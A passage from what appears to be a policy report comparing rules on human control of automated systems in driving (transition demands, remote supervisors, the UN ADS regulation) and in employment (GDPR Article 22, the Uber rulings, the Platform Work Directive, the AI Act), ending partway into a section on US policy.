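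Norway's representative objected that these extensions might bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the talks, *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence on the safety of the earlier versions before they were changed again. The chair of the drafting group answered that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety defects. The working party then sent the amendments on for a vote in June 2026. ETSC called the result a "grey zone", because the driver remains fully responsible and may have to step in within a split second after a long period of only watching. That criticism is fair, because the driver does less with her hands under the amendments but must still be ready for as much as before.

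According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), European governments may vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve a prominent system of this kind, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which the company now calls Tesla Assisted Driving. Despite the old name, the driver must supervise it throughout. Finland has already approved it (Euronews, *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote*, 2026), and France will vote in favour, according to Emirates 24|7's *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026).

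### Level 3: answering a transition demand

At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals her to. The main rules are in UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping systems. The first version, in force since January 2021, capped the speed at 60 km/h, and the amended version of January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h. Both limit the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. While active, the system must perform the whole driving task, obey traffic rules and avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

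The driver must remain available to take back the driving. The car must issue a transition demand, a request that she do so, if she unfastens her belt or leaves her seat for more than a second. It must also warn her if, in the last 30 seconds, it has detected fewer than two signs that she is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car issues a transition demand. She can therefore read a report, but not sleep or climb into the back.

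A transition demand proceeds as follows:

1. The car recognises that it will need the driver. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to be able to stop before the exit if she never answers. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem.
2. The car continues to drive. Any film or email on its built-in screens disappears, and the demand must become more insistent within 4 seconds.
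3. The driver takes over, for instance by taking hold of the wheel. The system confirms that she is attentive, usually from the direction of her gaze or head, before it switches off in response.
4. If she does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began. It turns on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until it stands still. It stops in its lane or, if it is able to change lanes, somewhere safer such as the hard shoulder.

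After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin at once. After the manoeuvre, the driver cannot reactivate the system until she has restarted the car.

The ten seconds are the shortest time for which the car must normally keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over, not the time she has to deal with a danger. If a lorry sheds its load just ahead, she could not take over in time, so the regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself. Level 3 therefore leaves the most urgent problems to the machine and uses the human for those that can wait.

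The veto is also weaker than at level 2. According to the introduction to UNECE's regulation, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed clauses qualify this. She can override it by braking harder than the system does or by steering with enough force, and the force required depends partly on whether the system classifies her as attentive. Pressing the accelerator may have an effect, but it cannot make the system break its own safety requirements. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay switching off until the risk of collision has passed. This is reasonable, because a startled person who grabs the wheel may steer into the next lane, but it means that the system's assessment of the driver partly determines whether her veto works.

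Regulation 157 governs what manufacturers build, but drivers' duties come from national law, which can require more than responding to the system's demand to take over. Since 2017, German law has let a driver turn away from the traffic while such a system drives. She must still take over without delay if the system requests it, or if she should realise from obvious circumstances that it can no longer work as intended. She therefore has to stay alert enough to notice a burst tyre, for example, and take over without waiting for a request, even though she isn't watching the road.

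Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the term "user-in-charge" for a person who sits where she could take control while the car drives itself. She is not responsible for how the car drives, but she keeps other duties, such as making sure it is insured. She must be fit to drive and must respond to a transition demand, which is the car's request that she take over. The car must give her enough time to respond and deal safely with the situation if she doesn't.

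### Level 4: nobody need be ready to drive

A level 4 car doesn't need this reserve driver. If something fails, or the car reaches the edge of its domain, it must bring itself to a safe state. The passenger may be asleep, drunk, blind or too young to drive. Such cars are already common in some cities. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

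Under the British Act, a car drives autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A car that needed a remote person ready to take over immediately would not qualify. The safety principles used to decide whether to authorise a car must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for a licensed operator, an organisation with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. The operator need not assign a person to watch each car. In 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

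Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each car to have a "technical supervisor", an identifiable person who can work remotely and oversee several cars. She doesn't have to watch them continuously. If a car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van, it must put itself in a safe state and suggest a manoeuvre to her. It also sends her the data she needs to assess the suggestion, and she decides whether to allow it. She can deactivate the car at any time, and it will then stop in the safest place it can find.

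Under German law, the supervisor thus decides whether the car may perform an unusual manoeuvre, and she can deactivate the car altogether. If she specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and go into a safe state. Either one can therefore block a dangerous manoeuvre.

The supervisor mostly provides remote assistance, which SAE distinguishes from remote driving. A remote driver steers and brakes in real time over a data link, so she needs a clear picture and a fast, reliable connection. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it cannot resolve, while the car continues to do all the driving. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, says its assistants work this way. The car might request help identifying which of two lanes is closed, then use the answer as one input among several. It can usually wait at a standstill, so the assistant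 has time to think. The disadvantage is that she helps only with problems the car has detected, so it won't request help if it confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one.

### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Regulation 157 covers only motorway-type roads and assumes a driver in the seat. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UNECE body, voted under two treaties for the first global rules on automated driving systems in general, CTV News reported. More than half of the 62 parties to the first treaty, a 1958 agreement, voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, manufacturers can sell a car approved in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China do not belong to it, but they were among 13 countries that added the same rules to a 1998 agreement, under which members do not have to accept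 each other's approvals.

As of December 2026, the regulation under the older agreement, provisionally No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explainer from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" to take over the driving from those that don't. The system must check that the fallback user is ready before it hands over. If she doesn't respond, or if no fallback user is available, the car must put itself in a safe state. The rules extend the approach of Regulation 157 to many more kinds of road, and also allow cars in which nobody can take over.

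The new rules also change the method of regulation. Regulation 157 requires a demand to escalate within 4 seconds, which a tester can check with a stopwatch. The new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They put more weight on how the manufacturer manages safety, on a "safety case" and on monitoring cars in service. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The automated system must meet at least the standard of a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Officials use that driver as a benchmark for judging the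 machine, whereas at level 2 the competent and careful driver has to be a person in the car.

This is indirect control, as in the weapons rules, but with more outside checking. The approach suits systems that meet far more situations than anyone could list in a test. But officials depend on evidence that the manufacturer has chosen and on their own ability to find the gaps in its argument. Monitoring helps because a fault found in one car can be corrected in all of them, though too late to help a passenger in the first car.

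### American rules

In the United States, the federal government sets safety standards for vehicles, and the states decide who or what may drive on their roads. Manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting the federal standards, so no federal official approves each model before sale. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, compared vehicle regulation with defence. They found that federal transport policy had stopped assuming a human driver by 2018, while the Pentagon required human judgment over weapons. Many states still wanted a person in control, in some cases a safety driver behind the wheel.

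The US government is now considering the global rules it voted for. In January 2026, the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, invited comments on the draft and asked in particular whether it would conflict with existing American standards. Countries in the 1998 agreement are expected to begin incorporating some or all of the rules into national law, but they can decline if they explain why in writing. The June vote therefore did not by itself change what an American manufacturer must do.

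The states have moved towards requiring permits and setting operating conditions. California's 2018 rules let companies test cars with nobody inside if they had a permit and a communication link to a trained remote operator. From July 2026, another Californian law requires driverless cars to have a voice link so that police and firefighters can speak to a remote person. It also lets emergency officials outside the company direct it to keep its fleet out of an area. A 2025 Texas law requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, and companies must declare, among other things, that a vehicle can bring itself to a safe state if its automation fails.

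### One motorway trip at three levels

Suppose a woman travels home along 100 kilometres of motorway. Halfway there, workers have just shifted the lanes to the left, and yellow temporary lines cross the old white ones. Ten kilometres later, a ladder falls from the van in front, and then she reaches her exit.

In a level 2 car, she has to know what the system handles badly and watch for it throughout the drive. At the roadworks, the car may follow the old white lines towards a barrier without warning her, because it has not detected a problem. She must see this and steer. The car must have automatic emergency braking, which may stop it before it hits the ladder, but she cannot count on that and should already be braking. At the exit, she either tells the system to change lanes or drives off the motorway herself. She can override the system or switch it off at any time. But if she has been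 looking ahead while thinking about dinner, the car's checks will not have detected her inattention, and she may override the system too late.

In a level 3 car, she reads a report on the central screen. She needs to know what a transition demand looks and sounds like and how to respond, but she doesn't need to know which lane markings the system can misread. When the car detects the roadworks, it issues a demand and the report disappears. She looks up, takes the wheel and has to make sense of the cones and yellow lines quickly. If she had fallen asleep a few kilometres earlier, the car could have taken most of a minute to detect this, warn her, issue a demand and begin to stop. After the roadworks, she hands the driving back and returns to her report. When the ladder falls, the car brakes hard without her input. If she snatches at the controls, it may keep control until the danger has passed.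 It gives her plenty of notice of the exit, because it must be able to stop before the slip road if she doesn't respond.

In a level 4 car on a German motorway, she can sleep in the back. She needs to know only where she is going, and at most she may have a button to request a stop. The car handles the ladder and the exit without help. At the roadworks, it can get through only by crossing a solid line that the workers forgot to cover. It stops and sends a proposed path to the technical supervisor, who examines the camera images and approves it. The car then drives itself through. A supervisor who is unsure can refuse the path or deactivate the car, but the car then stays stopped on the motorway, which is itself dangerous.

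The passenger has no part in any of this, and the supervisor's part is small. Most of the control lies with engineers and officials who acted long before the journey. The engineers tested how the car behaves when lane markings conflict. The officials decided whether the evidence was good enough and approved the area in which the car may operate. If they had excluded this stretch of motorway, the car would have had to take her home by another road or not at all.

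## What must a human be able to do under labour law?

In labour law, the overseer reviews the system's decisions for the employer, and the person at risk is the worker whom the system hires, schedules, rates or dismisses. The reviewer may be a line manager, a recruiter or a member of a fraud team. Unlike a driver who overrides her car's steering to save her own life, a reviewer who overrides a dismissal saves someone else's job, and may have to justify the decision to her own boss. The rules therefore cover the reviewer's authority and independence as well as her abilities, and they give the worker rights against the employer.

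The reviewer usually has time to think, because few dismissals must happen within seconds and the deadlines in labour rules run in days or weeks. An employer can also reinstate a dismissed worker, whereas nobody can recall a shell after firing it. The main difficulty is making sure that the reviewer uses the time to examine the case.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to employers of every kind since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Dismissing a worker or rejecting a job application would normally count. Regulators and the EU's Court of Justice treat the right as a ban, so employers must comply even if no worker objects.

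The ban has three exceptions. An employer may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the worker, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the worker explicitly consents. Regulators distrust consent at work because few people feel free to refuse their employer. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must still let the worker obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. A human may therefore be involved before the decision, which takes it outside the ban, or afterwards, if the worker asks.

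Because the ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an employer might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a reviewer counts only if her oversight is more than a token gesture. She must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. An experienced manager who must follow a fraud score lacks authority even if she understands it, and a trainee who may cancel a dismissal lacks competence if he doesn't know what the score measures. The guidelines don't say how long a review should take or how often a reviewer should disagree with the system, so a court has to infer from other evidence whether the review was real.

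### Uber's fraud team

The Amsterdam courts had to do this when drivers challenged Uber for closing their accounts over alleged fraud. Two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same team of reviewers. Uber's software scanned for signs of fraud, and a specialised team then investigated under internal protocols. Two members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the lower court accepted Uber's description of this process and found meaningful human intervention.

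In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its Krakow team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case. The court had seen no example of the team talking to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and using the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Nobody at Uber had heard these drivers' side. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an analysis by another law firm, adds that Uber had told each of them the decision was final.

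The appeal court's approach is better, because a rule that two people must agree reveals little about what either of them considers. Two employees who read the same fraud signal under the same protocol can easily make the same mistake. A phone call to the driver might provide information the software did not have, such as a closed road that explains a detour. The ruling also means that employers need records, because a court may treat even careful reviews as symbolic if reviewers don't document them.

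According to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, the court also ruled that trade secrecy did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. In October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply.

The appeal court's rulings that day, on Uber and the ride-hailing company Ola, covered much more than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists the processes the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, estimating the probability of fraud and deactivating accounts. No company could have a person review every ride it assigns, but the drivers had brought these cases largely to obtain information, and a platform can explain how it assigns rides without such a review.

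Uber's later dispute with the Dutch data protection authority concerned decisions that the authority found no human had reviewed. In August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated others for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

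Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief, that a human reviewed each case before any permanent deactivation for fraud, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. If the fine survives the appeal, employers will struggle to argue that a machine may suspend people as long as a human later decides whether to dismiss them. That seems right for drivers who live on each week's fares, since even a short suspension costs them pay they may never get back.

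### Relying on a score

Often one company produces a score and another acts on it. Each can then deny making an automated decision, the first because it only supplied a number and the second because an employee signed the letter. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this arrangement in December 2023 in the SCHUFA case, which Biber describes as its first case on Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender had refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision.

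The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when establishing, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. In the case before it, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. Employment contracts fit this description too. Suppose a software firm scores job applicants out of 100, and a recruiter rejects nearly everyone below 60. The firm could then be making automated decisions about the applicants, even though the recruiter reads every name on the list. The court did not specify how much reliance is too much. But the test depends on whether the decision-maker ever departs from the score, which is harder to fake than a signed approval.

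In February 2025 the court ruled on what a person may learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, because she could not use it to understand the result. It might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

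An answer of that kind, such as "You would have passed with two more years' experience", could be very useful to a rejected applicant because it gives her something to check and dispute. It also helps the reviewer, who can hardly judge whether a score is mistaken without knowing what would have changed it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has stricter rules for people who find work through apps, such as couriers and drivers. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers systems that "take or support" decisions. So a platform can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the process, as it might under Article 22.

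Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that does the worker equivalent harm. Platforms may still let software assign orders and set prices, but they must explain those decisions on request and, in most cases, review them.

Platforms must also employ enough people to oversee how their systems' decisions affect workers. These overseers need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the power to override the system. The directive protects them from dismissal, discipline and other bad treatment for doing it. This protection is an important addition to the GDPR test because a reviewer with full authority on paper may still approve everything if she expects trouble for reinstating too many people. At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of its systems together with workers'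 representatives. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The platform must tell a worker in writing, by her first working day, what data its systems use, which factors matter most and on what grounds it suspends people. If it suspends her, it must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. She can speak to a contact person who is competent to discuss the facts, and she can request a review, which the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

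The directive also bars platforms from using the systems to process data on a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to predict whether she will join a union or go on strike. If a platform complies, human reviewers do not have to detect scores based on such data.

The clause reserving suspensions to a human does not specify how she must decide. The separate clause on overseers requires training and authority, but the directive does not expressly require the person who suspends an account to be an overseer. On a literal reading, a platform could comply by having a clerk accept the system's recommendation in five seconds. Courts may well apply the GDPR's stricter test, since the directive builds on that regulation and the same authorities enforce much of the directive. Until they do, platforms have some room to argue that such an approval is enough.

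Another weakness is that the rights to an explanation and review do not extend to self-employed people who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. The rules on automated systems otherwise generally protect the self-employed as well as employees, which matters because many platforms treat their workers as freelancers. A freelance courier may first have to establish whether the exclusion applies to her. The directive helps by presuming that she is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work, and the platform must then prove otherwise.

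### Who has adopted the directive

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive.

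Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026). France was still drafting. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reported that the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them.

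Unions fear that some countries will weaken their existing labour laws when implementing the directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The directive forbids governments from using it to justify lowering existing protection. In Germany the argument is also about who the employer is, since food delivery there relies on subcontractors. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, wants platforms to employ couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour. The directive requires equal protection for subcontracted workers, but a courier hired by one company and suspended by another company's software may struggle to find the person who can reinstate her.

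### The AI Act

Supermarkets, warehouses and banks fall outside the Platform Work Directive unless they organise work through a platform. For their workers, the main rules beyond the GDPR will come from the EU's AI Act. It classes AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to recruit, promote or dismiss people, monitor their performance, or allocate tasks according to their behaviour or personal traits.

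The Act divides oversight between the company that builds the system and the employer that uses it. Under Article 14, the builder must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot when it malfunctions;
- stay alert to automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
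- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. Neither Article 26 nor Article 14, which concerns what the overseer could do, requires the overseer to examine each decision. An employer could therefore comply with both and still breach the GDPR if its trained and authorised overseer never looked at a particular dismissal.

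These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amends the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law has applied since 27 July 2026, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). *EU AI Act Update* (Cooper, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the postponement gives standards bodies more time to write the technical standards. Employers that breach Article 26 will risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Omnibus, companies also no longer have to "ensure" that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They only have to take measures that support their learning.

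The Omnibus on AI did not change Article 22 of the GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a separate bill that would let companies use the article's contract exception even where a human could have taken the same decision. An employer would no longer have to show that it could not reasonably use a human. The worker would keep her right to human intervention after the decision, so human involvement would move from before the decision to after it.

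### Britain, California and the ILO

Britain has already moved in that direction. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

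The British test resembles the European one, but failing it has milder consequences. An employer may generally automate significant decisions if it tells the worker and lets her respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter ban still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A British employer can therefore often go without a reviewer until a worker complains.

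California has the most exact definition of human involvement. Regulations under the state's privacy law cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as hiring, pay, suspension and dismissal. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who reads only the score fails the test, however senior she is. This definition improves on the word "meaningful" because a lawyer can ask the manager about each part separately, such as what a score of 70 means, what else she read, and whether she could have said no.

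If nobody meets the definition, the business must notify workers, explain on request how it used the technology, and in many cases let them opt out. It does not have to offer the opt-out if workers can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The definition does not specify how much time the reviewer needs, so a manager who has to decide 200 cases in a morning might still formally meet it.

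The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted its first convention on platform work in 2026. It binds only countries that ratify it. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch were still urging governments to ratify it in December, and hope it will set a minimum standard for app workers everywhere. It could matter more to a courier outside Europe than any of the other rules, but only once her government has ratified it and passed laws to apply it.

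### Cost, delay and collective bargaining

Employers can argue that examining each decision is expensive and slow. In *EU Platform Work Directive*, written for an employment law firm, Parekh and Bell expect the stricter rules on automated systems to be challenging in some countries. A platform needs reviewers who speak the workers' languages and know local conditions, including at night and at weekends. Delay can also hurt other people. If customers report that a driver has threatened them, the platform will want to suspend him at once, but the directive requires a human to decide, with no exception for emergencies.

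The burden of human review depends on which decisions require it. If a large platform suspended 300 people a day and each review took 20 minutes, the reviews would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time jobs. A company with tens of thousands of couriers could afford that. It could not afford 20 minutes of review for every order it assigns, but the directive doesn't require that. Uber called its fine disproportionate partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, as Sterling reported. With so few cases, reviewing each one would probably have cost very little.

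Employers have a better argument, which is that human review can make decisions worse. People are inconsistent, and a tired or prejudiced reviewer may make a fair system less fair. Experiments are needed to test whether reviewers improve decisions, since a legal duty to have a reviewer doesn't show that they do.

Unions can object that review comes too late, because by the time someone reads the appeal, the worker has lost pay and perhaps missed a rent payment. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli describe, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These are workers' own accounts from a place without the EU's rules, but they suggest that mistakes are common and that review often corrects them only after the worker has lost income.

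Individual review also doesn't fix an unfair rule. Suppose a platform suspends every courier whose rating falls below 4.6 out of 5. A conscientious reviewer will check the rating, find that it is 4.5 and uphold the suspension. To change the threshold, workers have to bargain over it together. Rules can also harm workers without producing a decision that they would think to contest. In 2020 a court in Bologna found that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike, and riders who were offered worse shifts might never have known why.

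The European Parliament and Council partly met this objection. Platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, and the platform must pay if it has more than 250 workers in the country. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact one another. But a platform that has consulted can go ahead over the representatives' objections, and the directive asks governments only to encourage collective bargaining. The unions' argument is strongest for thresholds, rankings and pay formulas, which affect everyone alike. It is weaker for the facts of a single case, where a worker needs someone to look at her evidence, whatever her union has negotiated.

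### A courier's suspended account

In a hypothetical case, a courier delivers meals by bicycle in Tallinn in March 2027, and Estonian law gives her only the directive's minimum rights. In one week, four customers report that their food never came. Her phone's location data put her 150 metres from each address when she marked the orders as delivered. The platform's software calculates a high probability of fraud and recommends suspending her. In fact, all four customers live in a block whose entrance is in a back courtyard, where phones lose their signal, and someone has been stealing the bags from the hallway.

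The software may recommend a suspension, but a human has to make the decision. A reviewer who sees only the score and clicks "suspend" has not considered all the relevant data, which the GDPR guidelines require. The platform can say that a human decided, but a court that followed the Amsterdam ruling could find her part symbolic. A better reviewer would notice that all four complaints came from one building, check whether other couriers had trouble there and call the courier. She could then refuse the suspension, and the directive would protect her if her manager disliked the result.

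Suppose she suspends the account anyway on 1 March, and the courier requests a review five days later. The courier also asks for her personal data and an explanation under the GDPR. The dates are then as follows.

| Date | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
| Her first working day | Tell her what data its systems use and the grounds for suspension |
| 1 March | Have a human take the decision, and give written reasons by the time the suspension takes effect |
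| 6 March | Receive her request for review, and let her discuss the facts with a competent contact person |
| 15 March | Have corrected the suspension by now, if it infringed her rights |
| 20 March | Have answered her request for review in writing by now |
| 6 April | Have answered her GDPR request by now, unless it extends the time by up to two months |

In the table, the deadline for correcting a wrongful decision falls before the deadline for answering the worker's request. On the directive's plain wording, the two weeks for correction start when the platform takes the decision, while the two weeks for answering start when the request arrives. A platform that used all its time to answer would already have missed the deadline for correction, so a careful platform would finish the review by 15 March. Even then, the courier could go two weeks without income from the app, because nothing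 in the directive suspends the decision while she contests it.

The written reasons matter a great deal because they can show her what evidence to gather, which a label like "suspected fraud" would not. If the platform tells her that the decision rests on four deliveries and her location at the time, she can photograph the courtyard and name another courier who had the same problem. If the reviewer still refuses, she can take the dispute to a court or another impartial body, and the court can order the platform to produce its evidence. The platform is not allowed to punish her for complaining. How much she can recover for the lost weeks depends partly on national liability rules.

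The platform might instead leave her account open but send her fewer orders. If her income falls by half, she could argue that the harm is equivalent to a restriction, so a human should have made the decision. If it falls by a tenth, the software is probably allowed to decide alone. She can still ask for an explanation and a review, but first she has to notice the drop and suspect that the platform caused it.

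In Berlin, she could rely on fewer rights, because Germany has not passed a law to apply the directive and a worker generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. Under the GDPR, she could still challenge a suspension that no human had meaningfully considered and demand an explanation within a month. But she would have no right to written reasons on the first day or to an answer within two weeks. From December 2027, the AI Act will require the platform to have a trained person with authority oversee the fraud software in both Berlin and Tallinn, but it will not require that person to telephone her.

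## How do the three sets of rules differ, and can one definition serve them all?

Military, driving and labour rules all require human control, but at different moments and for different reasons. The table below compares them on the four criteria. The weapons column combines the American directive with the UN text, and the work column uses EU law. The driving column covers level 3, where a person may stop watching the road but must stay ready to drive.

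| Criterion | Weapons | Level 3 driving | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Mostly before launch | During the journey, normally with at least 10 seconds to respond | Mostly after the software's output, with two weeks for a platform to answer a request for review |
| Understanding | The weapon's limits and its likely effects | What a transition demand looks like and how to respond | What the output means and the facts of the case |
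| Veto | After launch, on some weapons only | Braking or steering, which the car may briefly delay | Rejecting a recommendation or reversing a decision |
| Traceability | A responsible chain of command | The driver or a company, depending on whether the system was driving | The employer or platform, which may owe the worker reasons |

The fields differ most on timing. Vehicle rules set a period of ten seconds and labour law sets one of two weeks, while military rules give no figure. Labour law does require some control before the harm, since only a human may suspend a platform worker, but that person acts after the software has assessed the case.

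The overseers also need different kinds of knowledge. A commander has to predict what a weapon will do in a valley, though not which radar it will hit. A reviewer has to find out what happened to one courier. The level 3 driver needs to know the least, because the car must detect the problem.

A driver's veto acts directly on the machine, while a reviewer's veto depends on her position in a company, because her boss may punish her for rejecting a fraud score. Labour law is also the only one of the three sets of rules that entitles the affected person to an explanation. The vehicle and weapons rules give no such right to an injured pedestrian or to a family whose house is hit by a munition.

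### Four facts that explain the differences

Labour law can rely so heavily on review because the harm can often be undone. A platform can reopen a courier's account and pay for the lost weeks, although it may not be able to make up for an eviction in the meantime. Nobody can reverse a death on a road or in an air strike, so the rules for weapons and driving have to prevent the harm.

The speed of events helps explain why those two fields prevent it differently. A driver sits in the car and can often take over within seconds, and the car can stop if she doesn't. A commander may have no link to a munition she launched an hour ago, and in air defence she may have a link but no time to use it. However, organisations partly choose their own speed. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military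 targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An employer can also leave too little time for checking if it gives a manager 200 cases to decide in a morning. In such cases, the shortage of time is a reason to slow the process down rather than accept weak control.

Who bears the harm also matters. A driver who ignores a transition demand risks her own life, so lawmakers can assume that she wants to respond well, even if she is distracted. A reviewer who wrongly approves a suspension usually loses nothing, and a commander's mistake may kill people she will never meet. When the harm falls on others, there is reason to give workers rights and to require records from reviewers. There is equal reason to give civilians in war such rights, but they could not use them before an attack, and military rules rely on commanders and lawyers to consider their interests.

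Lastly, the rules depend on why lawmakers want a human at all. They may think that people perform better than the machine, or that a human must answer for the decision however well the machine performs. Driving rules mostly follow the first reason, since they let the person sleep once the car can drive as safely as a competent and careful person. Article 22 of the GDPR fits the second reason better, because none of its exceptions is for software that makes fewer mistakes than managers do.

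Both reasons appear in the weapons debate. International humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines, and some governments want new rules to close what they see as an accountability gap, according to In den Bosch, who chaired the UN expert group and spoke to Reuters (carried by ThePrint). Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, told the group that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. The engineer Mary Cummings takes the opposite approach. As Calvert (2025) summarises her argument in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, people make mistakes when they work with automation, so officials should certify machines to take over the tasks that machines do better. Calvert also cites another researcher, Skeete, who noted that nobody has settled how to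 certify that a machine outperforms people at safety-critical tasks.

If machines keep improving, each safer model will weaken the case for a human driver. There will still be reason to have a person answer for a dismissal, because that reason never depended on the person being more accurate than a machine.

### American policy on weapons and cars

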